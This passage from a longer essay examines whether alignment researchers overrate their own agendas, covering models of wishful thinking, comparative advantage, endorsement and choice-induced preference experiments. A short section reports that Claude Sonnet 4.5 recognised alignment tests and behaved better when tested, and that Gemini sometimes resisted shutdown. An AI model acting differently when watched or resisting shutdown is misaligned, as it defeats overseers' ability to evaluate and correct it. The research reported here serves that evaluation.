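Let *u* be how much more pleasant it is for her to expect that the agenda matters than that it doesn't, and let *θ* (theta) be how easily she can bend her beliefs. She picks the *q* that makes *qu* − D/θ as large as possible. The solution is

q = p·e^(θu) / [p·e^(θu) + 1 − p]

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It multiplies the odds that the agenda matters by e^(θu), where e is about 2.72.

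If an agenda has a 20% chance of mattering and *u* and *θ* are both 1, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by e gives 2.72 to 4, or a probability of 40.5%, so the researcher roughly doubles her estimate of the agenda's chances. Beyond that point, the penalty for inaccuracy rises faster than the pleasure. An accurate belief gives her 0.20 units of pleasure with no penalty. Believing 40.5% gives her 0.405 units minus a penalty of 0.109, or 0.296 overall. Believing 60% would leave her with only 0.218, and at 80% the penalty would exceed the pleasure.

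The same multiplier has very different effects depending on what the evidence supports:

| Chance the evidence supports | Chance the researcher believes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

So the model predicts distortion where the answer is uncertain, not that researchers will cling to an agenda that everyone can see has failed. The distortion grows with *u* and *θ*. If the researcher had twice as much at stake, or could distort her beliefs twice as easily, she would turn a probability of 20% into 65%.

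Caplin and Leahy also suggest reading *p* as mainstream expert opinion. The person then chooses which expert to believe, and the penalty is larger for an expert further from the consensus. This reading may suit alignment better, since the evidence rarely supports any exact figure and a researcher can usually find a respected colleague who shares her hopes.

In the model, researchers can rate their own agenda above others even if they didn't choose it. Suppose a lottery assigns two researchers to two agendas, each with a 20% chance of mattering. If each researcher cares only about her own agenda's success, she will give it a 40.5% chance and the other agenda 20%. Someone who only wanted the world to be safe would be equally pleased if the other agenda worked, so she would overestimate both. She will rate her own agenda higher only if she also wants to be one of the people who helped, or to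 keep her job and reputation.

In a second version of the model, people distort how they interpret new evidence instead of their overall belief. After seeing a result, they exaggerate how likely it would have been if what they hope for were true. They then apply Bayes' rule correctly to that exaggerated likelihood, so their reasoning feels sound to them.

In the earlier example, a sound agenda fails the test one time in four and an unsound one three times in four, so a failure should lower a researcher's confidence in her agenda from 80% to 57%. If she persuades herself that the test was harsh, and that even a sound agenda would fail it half the time, her confidence falls only to 73%. If she reasoned this way after each of five failures in a row, she would still be 35% confident, when she should be below 2%.

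Caplin and Leahy's agents also prefer to learn the truth late, because they can enjoy a hopeful belief only while the question is open. On their model, we would expect some researchers to put off the experiment that could settle whether their agenda works. Wishful thinking could also affect which agenda they join. The researcher who got 0.296 units from a 20% chance would prefer it to an agenda certain to deliver 0.25, although the gamble is really worth 0.20. But Caplin and Leahy point out that someone with accurate beliefs and a taste for long shots would choose the same way, so we would need to know her beliefs as well as her choice to identify wishful thinking.

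### When mistakes cost the researcher little

In *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), agents also enjoy optimism, but here a distorted belief harms them only through the worse decisions it leads to. Someone who expects to be rich, for example, saves too little and is poorer later. The best beliefs are those that bring the most happiness over a lifetime, counting both the pleasant anticipation and the consequences of the bad decisions.

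In this model, some optimism nearly always makes a researcher better off. If she is already dividing her time between two projects in the best way, a slight change in the division makes almost no difference to her results, but even slight optimism gives her pleasure. Suppose each percentage point of optimism gives her one unit of pleasure, and *x* points lead to decisions that lose her x²/20 units. One point then loses her only 0.05 units. She does best at ten points, where she gains ten units and loses five. At twenty points, the losses cancel the gains.

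Better evidence restrains a researcher's optimism about her agenda in Caplin and Leahy's model, while in Brunnermeier and Parker's, having something to lose by being wrong does. Brunnermeier and Parker note that professional weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds make very accurate predictions, and that this doesn't seem to come from practice alone. They also point to psychological experiments in which people were especially optimistic when the probabilities they reported didn't affect their payoffs. A researcher rating her agenda in an anonymous survey likewise has nothing riding on her answer. She should be more realistic when deciding whether to give the agenda another five years.

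Slow feedback allows distortion in both models. If researchers can rarely learn much from results about whether an agenda reduces risk, they see little evidence against a hopeful belief and lose little by holding it. If the consequences arrive decades later, or fall mostly on other people, a researcher may have a full career and win prizes for her papers without being harmed by her mistake. Herd cites Kahneman and Klein, who concluded that experts develop reliable intuition only where the environment is regular, they get enough practice, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess meets these conditions, but Herd thinks broad questions about alignment don't.

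### The charge within alignment

Herd argues that bias affects alignment more than subjects with more direct evidence, and that its effects compound. A researcher is biased in selecting evidence, biased again in evaluating it, and then consults colleagues who have done the same. Herd roughly estimates that a fairly careful scientist, who reads both sides but is attached to a favourite way of framing the question, ends up at 69% when she should be at 50%, and that a typical participant in the studies ends up at 86%.

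Herd stresses that these figures depend heavily on guesses. The number for framing is a "pure wild guess", and Herd counts every effect a second time to allow for social influence. If we keep only the careful scientist's own biases in selecting, evaluating and remembering evidence, the same method raises 50% to about 56%. The method also assumes that rating an argument 12% higher multiplies the odds of a belief by 1.12. Compounding seems likely, but its extent in alignment is unknown.

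In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth says he thinks selection explains most of the field's preference for easy problems, but that individual newcomers also flinch away from hard ones. His example is Carol, who works on getting a model to report what it knows. She realises that a system able to tamper with its sensors could make problems undetectable, removing the feedback her methods need. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

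In Wentworth's account, she finds a justification only after that. She may assume the difficulty away because the problem would otherwise be impossible. She may say that she only aims for useful progress at the margin, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. He thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

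Any of Carol's justifications could be true. Solving a simplified problem is a normal way to make progress, and many people have defended at length the strategy of using earlier AI systems to align later ones. To show that Carol is rationalising, Wentworth needs evidence that she would have rejected the same argument if it had favoured a problem she was avoiding. He says the details of the rationalisations matter little, because someone who loses one will promptly find another. This makes his model hard to refute, since a researcher who changes her justification after a good objection might be rationalising or might have learned something.

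In the discussion under Wentworth's post, two people suggested more precisely which beliefs researchers protect. One proposed that they protect particular assumptions. Someone attached to keeping a dangerous AI sealed off from the world may refuse to imagine an AI vastly more capable than people, and overlook flaws in other safety plans for the same reason. The other, drawing on many conversations, thought that people protect the belief "my research is high value" rather than the belief that their approach will solve alignment. When this person explained why a direction was inadequate, the researcher usually accepted the problem but said the work was still a useful step or part of some larger solution.

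A researcher could lower her field rating of debate after every good objection and never lower her opinion of her own work, so anyone who measured bias only through field ratings would conclude that she was open-minded. Her fallback, that her work could fit into a larger solution, may also be harder to justify than it sounds. The same participant argued that fitting into one is itself a demanding requirement, and that people who appeal to a larger solution often don't know what the rest of it would look like.

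*What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how easily alignment researchers can justify work by its marginal effect. They can always imagine another future, so they can choose the one in which their work helps most. For example, some people argued for speeding up one input to AI progress now to leave less room for a sudden jump later. The argument works only if something else limits progress in the meantime. According to the essay, people tended to assume that the limit was whatever they weren't working on, while others were finding reasons to speed that up too.

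The essay suggests several motives, including the need to have an impact, and the money and prestige that come with work that looks important, but acknowledges that we can rarely know what led a particular person to accept a particular argument. Its best evidence of motive comes from the author, who once strongly downvoted a post criticising the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and now thinks the reason was probably fear of alienating OpenAI.

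Zhang makes a similar charge against effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that many alignment researchers come from. Zhang argues that if motivated reasoning were common there, errors in organisations' estimates of their own impact would mostly be overestimates, and more careful analysis would usually lower the estimates. Several cases fit this prediction. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had counted certain people's career changes among its main successes. When a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy asked those people more detailed questions, some gave the organisation much less credit.

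But the winner's curse would produce the same pattern even if all the organisations' errors were honest. Zhang claimed only that the cases were consistent with motivated reasoning, and later called the essay's theoretical parts stronger than its empirical ones. As a counterexample, one commenter recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, abandoned much of its early curriculum after deciding that it was having little effect.

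A year after publishing the essay, Zhang accepted two criticisms of it. It had treated effective altruists as a single group, although a small core makes most of the important decisions, and it had criticised what people did when their failures to act probably mattered more. Zhang's main complaint was that the essay had provoked a lot of heated argument, had produced no useful results that Zhang knew of, and probably hadn't been worth the time. A commenter thought this too harsh. People evidently can rate their own work poorly, though an essay is much easier to give up than a career.

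### Whether the charge proves too much

Some of Wentworth's readers doubted that the flinch was common. One commenter pointed out that researchers gain status by presenting a new difficulty, so Carol had a good reason to keep looking at hers. Almost all the alignment researchers this commenter knew said they were working on the main problem, and about 90% seemed to be doing good work by that standard. The commenter reasoned that these were intelligent people who cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help even if it succeeded, and would probably have worked that out.

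The commenter was judging friends and acquaintances, and may share their biases. The commenter also acknowledged that researchers elsewhere might be worse. The word "obviously" limits the argument, because both economic models predict the most distortion when the answer isn't obvious.

The commenter had a better argument, which was that Wentworth's view requires many separate mistakes. He considers many different agendas inadequate, and it would be surprising if the defenders of each one were avoiding valid objections to it and nobody could get through to them by stating those objections clearly. One reply was that the mistakes aren't independent, since a single protected assumption can hide the flaws in several plans. That is possible, but the researchers would also keep defending their agendas if they had considered the objections and found them weak, so somebody has to examine the objections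 to tell which explanation is right.

Another reply to the same commenter cited people who used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they would work on something else because they had to eat and have friends. If so, they knew they were making a compromise, which motivated reasoning would have let them avoid admitting.

The charge of motivated reasoning also applies to the people who make it. The essay about OpenAI criticises the field's turn towards practical work, and its author is now enthusiastic about a more theoretical agenda. Wentworth would have to reconsider a lot if most current alignment work turned out to be valuable. Herd notes that bias can favour pessimism as well as optimism, since some people take pride in being farsighted or in facing doom bravely. A critic with no agenda may still enjoy having seen through everyone else. If all sides have motives,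 pointing to one side's motives doesn't tell us which side is right.

Motivated reasoning can reduce how much an outsider learns from a researcher's praise. Suppose an outsider thinks an agenda is 50% likely to be sound, and hears someone who works on it endorse it. If such people endorse 95% of sound agendas and 30% of unsound ones, the outsider should raise that estimate to 76%. If motivated reasoning leads them to endorse 80% of unsound ones, the outsider should raise it only to 54%. The endorsement is then very weak evidence for the agenda, though it still isn't evidence against it.

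## Comparative advantage: when a high rating is correct

An outsider can also discount a researcher's praise for her own agenda too heavily. The researcher may be right that her agenda is the best one for her to work on, even if another agenda is better for the field and she would make faster progress on that other agenda.

Ana and Ben, for example, are choosing between interpretability and oversight. Each agenda has one post, and a unit of progress is equally valuable on either. The table gives the units each of them would make in a year:

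| | Interpretability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 |

If Ana works on interpretability and Ben works on oversight, they make 10 units of progress between them. If they swap, they make 9. Ana makes 2 fewer units on interpretability than she would on oversight, whereas Ben would make 3 fewer, so she has the comparative advantage in interpretability. She is right to work on it even though each of them would make more progress on oversight and she is better than Ben at both agendas.

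This depends on the shortage of posts. If oversight had room for two, Ana and Ben could both work on it and produce 12 units. But if getting in each other's way or running the same experiments reduced their output by more than 2 units, they would again do better to split up.

Ana's best choice also depends on what Ben does. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that comparative advantage matters only if other people respond to one's choice. If Ana leaves the oversight post open for Ben and he goes to work for a bank, she has given up 2 units for nothing. If he will work on interpretability whatever she does, she should take the oversight post.

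Ana therefore has to know a lot about other people. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and Matt were both considering either running the organisation or earning money to fund it. Considered alone, Todd might have had more impact as a donor, but after comparing themselves directly, they decided that he should run it. The comparison was unusually easy because it involved two jobs and two people who knew each other. A researcher choosing an agenda rarely knows who else might take her place or what they would do otherwise.

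People also use the term loosely to mean whatever they are best at. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post about hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes people who are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database and conclude that they should keep doing it. They have considered what they can supply but not how much anyone needs it. The post advises applying for other jobs anyway, because the hiring manager can see the other candidates. Similarly, a researcher who calls interpretability her comparative advantage may only mean that she is good at it.

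### The rating that Ana's choice supports

Ana's high personal rating of interpretability is correct. But if there were enough posts, two people like Ana and Ben would produce 12 units working on oversight and 7 working on interpretability, so she should give oversight the higher field rating. If she accurately answered a survey that asks for field ratings, such as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, she would rate her own agenda below the alternative, so her own-agenda gap would be negative.

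Her choice doesn't give other researchers a reason to follow her either. A newcomer who could produce 2 units on interpretability and 5 on oversight mainly learns that someone has filled the interpretability post. If Ana tells the newcomer that interpretability is the most promising agenda in alignment, she needs evidence about interpretability, which her own skills don't provide.

### An interpretability team on its own strengths

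The field's most detailed account of this kind is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out from a network's internals how it produces its answers. It stopped treating this as its main goal after disappointing progress, including with a technique called sparse autoencoders. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit its members' skills.

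The team lists five comparative advantages. Its members know how to work with a model's internals, such as by altering them to change its behaviour. They do "deep dives", in which they investigate a puzzling behaviour until they can explain it reliably. They are used to testing rival hypotheses about complex phenomena when nobody knows the right answer. They can identify the main factors behind a particular thing a model did. They also have tools for unsupervised discovery, which turn up explanations that a researcher wouldn't have thought of.

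None of these skills depends on believing that complete reverse-engineering is possible. The team says its new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, but that whether it qualifies is the wrong question. It would rather ask how people with these skills can have the most impact.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, so Google DeepMind doesn't count the project as mechanistic interpretability. But it considers interpretability researchers the best people to do it, because they had practice working with model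 internals.

The team sometimes uses none of its specialist tools. When it investigated why Gemini sometimes resisted being shut down, it began by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the instructions. The problem turned out to be ambiguity about whether Gemini should finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

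In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains how the team he leads selects problems. The team starts with everything that might help, then narrows the list to what seems critical, what suits interpretability researchers, and finally what it can test on today's models. It therefore considers its own skills only when choosing among problems that already seem important.

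The account is stronger on what the team can do than on what everyone else can do. It acknowledges that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique" to interpretability and that it is difficult to judge whether safety research has too little of it. The team's impression is that this mindset is more common in interpretability than among people who develop frontier language models. That would support a comparative advantage, but it is only an impression, from people with an interest in the answer. (The team also admits to a bias towards fancy techniques, and thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive work.)

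The team also calls on others to join its approach. Comparative advantage partly supports this, because the appeal is mainly to interpretability researchers with similar skills. The team tells them that they know their own situation best, and that perhaps they should do something else if a project doesn't suit interpretability's strengths. But it also says that the approach is the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability. This is a field rating, a claim about where extra effort would help, and the team supports it with separate arguments. One is that the team learned much more once it tested its methods on practical tasks.

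In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact or by comparative advantage. He thought this steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. If Ngo is right, Ana may be unable to estimate her 6 and her 8 for the work that matters most, and will drift towards work whose value is easier to foresee. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches. The team agrees that some people in the field should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do because they enjoy it.

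### Spreading the field's bets

Even if everyone had the same skills, some researchers would be right to work on an agenda they thought inferior. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. They all use the photographs because they agree that these are more promising. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

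Kitcher gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, but by less with each extra person. One version is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where *n* is the number of people, *p* is the chance of success if unlimited people used the method, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can work, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two.

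Say that *p* is 50% for the better method and 30% for the other, that *k* is 0.2, and that the field has 20 people:

| People on the better method | People on the other method | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

Splitting the 20 researchers 11 to 9 between the two methods gives the field its best chance of success. If all 20 start on the better method, the last to join adds only 0.2 percentage points to that chance, but would add 5.4 points by moving to the other method. That researcher could accept that the neglected method is less promising and still give it a much higher personal rating. They could also reasonably tell a funder that the next grant should go to it.

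This argument helps only people on neglected agendas. Once the field has split 11 to 9, another person adds about one point on either method, so the argument barely favours one over the other. A small field may also do better to concentrate. With the same numbers but only two researchers, both should use the better method. Some methods produce little until a critical mass of people use them, so a lone researcher who switches to one adds almost nothing. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can take the whole group along may be useful in such cases.

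He also shows that selfish motives can produce a reasonable split. If each of the 20 wanted only a prize, and everyone on the successful method had an equal chance of winning it, some would leave the crowded method for better odds. With these numbers, they would settle at 14 and 6, which gives the field nearly its best chance of success.

Kitcher adds that personal investment and loyalty may sometimes help science. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no force could be large enough to move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for it, even if du Toit was unreasonable. So an alignment researcher who overrates a neglected agenda through motivated reasoning may be doing useful work, though the rating will still mislead anyone who relies on it.

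### Commitment without belief

Researchers can also commit themselves to an agenda without overrating it. In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Fleisher describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think its colours warn predators that it is poisonous. Ellie agrees that this is more likely, but she takes up a newer theory, that the colours are signals between moths, because few people are working on it. She defends the newer theory in papers for years and sometimes states outright that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

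A researcher who *endorses* a theory, in Fleisher's sense, treats it as a premise in their research, plans further work around it and feels obliged to defend it. They must think it could be true, but they may think it less likely than its rivals. Suppose one theory has an 80% chance of being true and another has a 20% chance. We want some people to work on the second, and Fleisher argues that they can do so rationally while still giving it only a 20% chance.

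A wider range of reasons can justify endorsing a theory than believing it. Fleisher borrows from the philosopher Strevens the idea that researchers should value their marginal contribution, meaning how much they increase a project's chance of success. A researcher's talents, contacts, access to equipment and enthusiasm for the work all affect this contribution, but none of them is evidence that the theory is true. Fleisher says in *A Defense of Endorsement* that a preference for one's own theory can be a good reason to endorse it, but would be irrational motivated reasoning if it affected belief.

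Some benefits of working on a theory aren't reasons to endorse it. If working on a theory would put Ellie's lab near a good sandwich shop, she might be less hungry and think better. But Fleisher excludes this benefit because research fields don't accept such reasons for choosing a theory. A debate researcher's friendships and salary should probably be excluded too, though they may be good personal reasons to keep working on debate.

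Fleisher also wants researchers to be able to keep endorsing a theory after bad news, because a striking result against a theory sometimes turns out to be misleading, and a field loses something if people abandon costly programmes at once. His formal model includes a constraint he calls *Inertia*, under which endorsing a theory makes continued endorsement more valuable, even after the theory's probability drops sharply. This comes close to rewarding people for having already chosen, but it applies only to what they endorse. Their estimate of the theory's chances should still fall with the evidence, so an advocate can benefit the field by persisting with a theory while reporting lower odds for it.

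Another philosopher, Elizabeth Jackson, finds endorsement "spineless", because a person can defend a claim in a lecture and disown it over drinks. Others think it is insincere. Fleisher replies that advocacy in research isn't deceptive, because colleagues expect it to start an argument and don't simply take the speaker's word. He says people should go by what they believe when they bet or advise on public policy.

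Alignment researchers often speak to colleagues, funders and students at once, and a student may well believe whatever an advocate says. A researcher who works on debate can defend it vigorously at a workshop, but she should give her actual estimate to a funder or in a survey meant to guide funding. If she did, endorsement would produce no own-agenda gap in field ratings. If her estimate has risen to match her advocacy, Fleisher's argument no longer applies to her.

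### Acquired skill and sunk cost

Ana's skills may come from an earlier choice. If she joined debate because it had an opening, she could still be one of the best people in the world at it six years later. Comparative advantage would then justify her staying, whatever led her to join.

Suppose a researcher makes 6 units of progress a year on debate. If she moved to interpretability, she would make 2 in the first year, 5 in the second and 8 in each year after that.

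| Years from now | Total if she stays | Total if she moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 |
| 10 | 60 | 71 |

She should stay if only the next four years matter, and move if she has five or more. Her six years on debate affect the table only through what she can do now. A colleague who had acquired the same skills in one year would have the same table and should make the same decision. Her skill is a sound reason to stay because it changes what she will achieve, but the time she spent acquiring it is a sunk cost.

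There is evidence that researchers' work has less impact when they move away from what they did before. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports on a study that measured how far researchers' papers departed from their earlier work. The papers closest to the earlier work were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the furthest. This "pivot penalty" held across career stages.

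Not all of the penalty for changing discipline comes from lost skill. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty in PhD admissions, among applicants who had little expertise or reputation to lose. It appeared to shrink by roughly three-quarters when someone who published in the new discipline wrote a recommendation letter, so some of it may depend on whether a newcomer seems to belong. But applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, so the admissions committees may have had reason for concern.

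The debate researcher shouldn't apply these figures directly to herself, because citations don't measure reduced risk and a move between two alignment agendas is usually much smaller than a change of discipline. Google DeepMind's team kept many of its skills when it changed its goals. The debate researcher's skill at running careful experiments with human judges might also be useful elsewhere.

A researcher who has spent six years on debate can say she is staying because "this is where my skills are" when she is really staying because she can't bear to think those years were wasted. Skill sounds like the better reason. She needn't be lying, since she really is skilled. But she may count every skill she would lose by moving to interpretability and overlook those she would keep, or compare her best work on debate with what she could do as a beginner in interpretability, ignoring that she would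 improve.

If she always plans four years ahead, she will choose to stay every time, because staying produces 24 units and leaving produces 23. Each choice looks reasonable, but after ten years she will have produced 60 units when she could have produced 71. A short horizon may be right for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, and the DeepMind team particularly values work that produces results in two to five years. But if she plans a ten-year programme on debate and uses a short horizon only when she thinks about leaving, she is probably making excuses.

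Even if her rating rests on her skill, it should change with news about the agenda. If an experiment shows that each unit of progress on debate is worth half what she thought, her 6 units a year are worth 3. She should then move even if she has only two years left, because in that time she would get 7 units on interpretability and only 6 on debate. Her skill at debate is the same as it was before the experiment, so it gives her no reason to dismiss the result.

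### Advice to a newcomer

The debate researcher could test her reasons by asking whether she would advise someone equally able, but without her skills, to join debate. The newcomer would have to train for either agenda. If debate would yield 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second and 6 a year after that, while interpretability would yield 2, 5 and then 8, the newcomer should choose interpretability. The researcher can give that advice and stay in debate for the next four years without contradicting herself.

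If a debate researcher says the newcomer should join debate, her skills can't be the whole reason for her high rating, because she is also claiming that debate is a good choice for someone without those skills. She may be right, perhaps because she knows of results that outsiders don't, but she has to defend that claim as a field rating. Her answer may not be impartial, since she would benefit from another student and would enjoy having a talented person agree with her.

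The test works only if the newcomer has the same opportunities as the researcher. If the debate group has no openings, she might send the newcomer elsewhere even though she thinks debate is the best agenda. If debate is short of researchers, she might recommend it even though she thinks interpretability matters more overall. She should therefore imagine that the newcomer could take her place, with the same funding and colleagues.

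If the debate researcher would advise the newcomer to go elsewhere, that doesn't prove that she should stay herself. She may be overestimating her skill at debate or how long she would take to learn something else, and the test doesn't check either. People who hire for other agendas could help her judge whether to switch. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much she would contribute, how much their next-best candidate would, and what that person would do if she took the job. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* treats it as common sense that a major switch suits people early in their careers better than experienced specialists. But the debate researcher still has to find out how much of her experience would transfer, and a list of her current strengths won't show that.

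## Does choosing something make people rate it higher?

Self-selection and motivated reasoning predict different things when a researcher picks an agenda. Suppose a student rates debate and interpretability equally, then takes a job on debate. If people talk themselves into what they have chosen, she should rate debate higher afterwards. Her rating should stay the same if self-selection is the whole explanation, though other people may learn something about her from her choice. The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who have tested since 1956 whether choosing a poster, a snack or a holiday makes people like it more.

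### Brehm's experiment

Jack Brehm ran the first *free-choice experiment*, and dozens of similar ones followed, according to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018). Brehm was a student of Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance.

In the usual version of the experiment, each participant first rates a set of items. The experimenter picks two that the participant rated about equally and asks which one they would rather have. The participant then rates all the items again. The experimenter measures the *spread*, which is how much the chosen item's rating rises plus how much the rejected item's rating falls. If both items start at 7, and the chosen one ends at 8 and the rejected one at 6, the spread is 2.

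Experimenters repeatedly found a positive spread. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) recounts that for fifty years psychologists took this as evidence that people were reducing dissonance. Anything bad about the chosen item, or good about the rejected one, clashes with the decision. A participant can remove the clash by liking the chosen item more and the rejected one less.

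This reading also explained why the spread was larger after hard choices than after easy ones, since someone who picks a poster they love over one they dislike has nothing to explain away. Researchers reported the effect in amnesia patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Lee and Holyoak (2024) still describe dissonance reduction as the common interpretation. The main alternative was Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Bem thought people work out what they like partly by observing what they have chosen, without needing to feel any discomfort. In both theories, the choice comes first and leads to the higher rating.

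If choosing something did make people rate it higher, that would support the suspicion that alignment researchers engage in motivated reasoning. It would mean people revise their opinions within minutes, even about something as minor as a poster.

### Two posters rated 7

Chen and Risen argued that the spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. They made three mild assumptions: people's ratings are right on average, each rating contains some error, and people's choices depend at least partly on what they prefer.

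Suppose a woman rates a red poster and a blue poster 7 out of 10 each. Her true liking is 6 for the red one and 8 for the blue one, but she saw the red one just after several ugly posters and hurried over the blue one. When the experimenter asks her to choose, she compares them side by side and takes the blue one. Later she rates both again. Her earlier errors are unlikely to recur, so on average she now gives the blue poster 8 and the red one 6. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, although she likes each poster exactly as much as she did at the start. The experimenter could have used her choice to predict that the blue poster's rating would probably rise, but the choice didn't cause the rise.

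If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which poster to call "chosen", the spread would have been +2 half the time and −2 the other half, or zero on average. She picks the poster she prefers more often than a coin would. If she picks it 75% of the time, the average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.

Many experiments had a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. Chen and Risen imagine Jane and John, who each rank one item seventh and another ninth out of fifteen. Jane then chooses the seventh and John the ninth. About a quarter of participants choose as John does. Researchers commonly measured how far the seventh and ninth items moved apart in each group. They dropped people like John from the group that chose, but couldn't drop them from the control group because nobody knew what its members would have chosen. Those people's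 two items were likely to move closer together, so the groups would differ even if choosing had no effect.

The larger spread after hard choices has the same explanation. When someone has rated one poster 9 and another 3, we already know which they prefer, so their choice adds almost no information.

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that under their assumptions the spread is always positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is false in general. If one item starts two points ahead, part of its lead is probably luck, so the ratings tend to move back together and the spread can be negative. They agree that the design is flawed, but argue that decades of consistently positive results therefore remain informative. However, they also proved that Chen and Risen are right when the two first ratings are equal, and their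 simulations produced a positive spread when the ratings were close. Dissonance researchers usually picked equal or close pairs because those choices are the hardest, so the correction supports less of the old evidence than it might seem to.

### A simulation in which nobody changes their mind

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, checked the argument by simulating the experiment. They gave each of 10 simulated participants a fixed true preference for each of 80 items. The program added random error to these preferences to produce a first set of ratings on a ten-point scale, then paired items with the same rating. From each pair, participants tended to choose the item they truly preferred. The program then produced a second set of ratings by adding new random error to the same true preferences. Izuma and Murayama ran the simulation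 10,000 times.

On average, the participants rated the items they had chosen above the ones they had rejected. The gap was clear after hard choices and barely noticeable after easy ones. When both items were attractive, it came mostly from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, mostly from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts all of this, since the uncomfortable part of a choice is giving up something good or accepting something bad. In the simulation, it happened by chance. A very high rating is probably above the participant's true liking for the item (the winner's curse again), so the ratings of both attractive items tended to fall. The rating of the item the participant truly preferred fell less because it started closer to their true liking.

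The size of this artefact depends on which measurements contain error. If the first ratings were perfect, two items rated 7 would be equally good, and a choice between them would not show which was better. With more error in the first ratings, the paired items really differ more, which makes the spread larger. Error in the second ratings hides that difference, so Izuma and Murayama found the largest artefact at moderate levels of rating error. Error in the choices only shrinks the artefact, and it disappears if people choose at random.

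A student choosing between agendas is likely to produce a large artefact. Her early ratings may rest on a few papers and a talk, but she might think for weeks about which job to take. Suppose a training programme asked applicants to rate every agenda, and asked them again after they had joined a group. Their ratings of the agendas they joined would tend to rise relative to others they had first rated equally, even if joining had no effect on anyone. (The researcher who chose among ten agendas learned nothing more before joining, so her rating had no reason to rise.)

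### Designs that remove the artefact

Chen and Risen proposed a better control group, whose members rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. The experimenter uses this late choice to label the chosen item and then calculates the spread between the two earlier ratings. The choice can't have caused this spread, because it came after both ratings. Any extra spread among people who chose after the first rating but before the second would be a real effect of choosing.

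The control group showed a spread, as the critique predicted. In Chen and Risen's first study, people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed no reliable spread beyond the control group's. When Chen and Risen made the choice more important and meaningful, they found some extra spread, though it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

This comparison works only if both groups' ratings and choices contain about the same amount of error. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports on a study by Sharot and colleagues, in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, provided they had made the choice themselves. This is uncertain evidence of a lasting effect because the control choices took place at the end of the three years, and Izuma and Murayama point out that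 people may choose more or less carefully after such a gap. They add that Sharot's team reported a significant difference between the real and control conditions only immediately after the choice, not at three years.

Another solution is to make sure the choice can't reflect a preference. In an earlier experiment, Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up for two milliseconds, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense. Participants raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but not when a computer did the picking. This method removes the artefact, but also most of the difficulty of deciding, because nobody weighed one destination against the other. It also depends on people believing a cover story.

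Experiments that use blind choices can have other flaws. Egan and colleagues had children choose between objects they couldn't see, then measured the children's preferences with another blind choice, which couldn't reveal a preference either. In their monkey experiment, each monkey made ten more choices, any of which might have changed its preferences again.

A third group of researchers misled people about what they had chosen. Participants saw two faces and picked the one they found more attractive, and the experimenters sometimes told them they had picked the other. Johansson (2013) reports that participants later chose the initially rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. The artefact should work against this result, because a person's first choice suggests that they preferred the other face.

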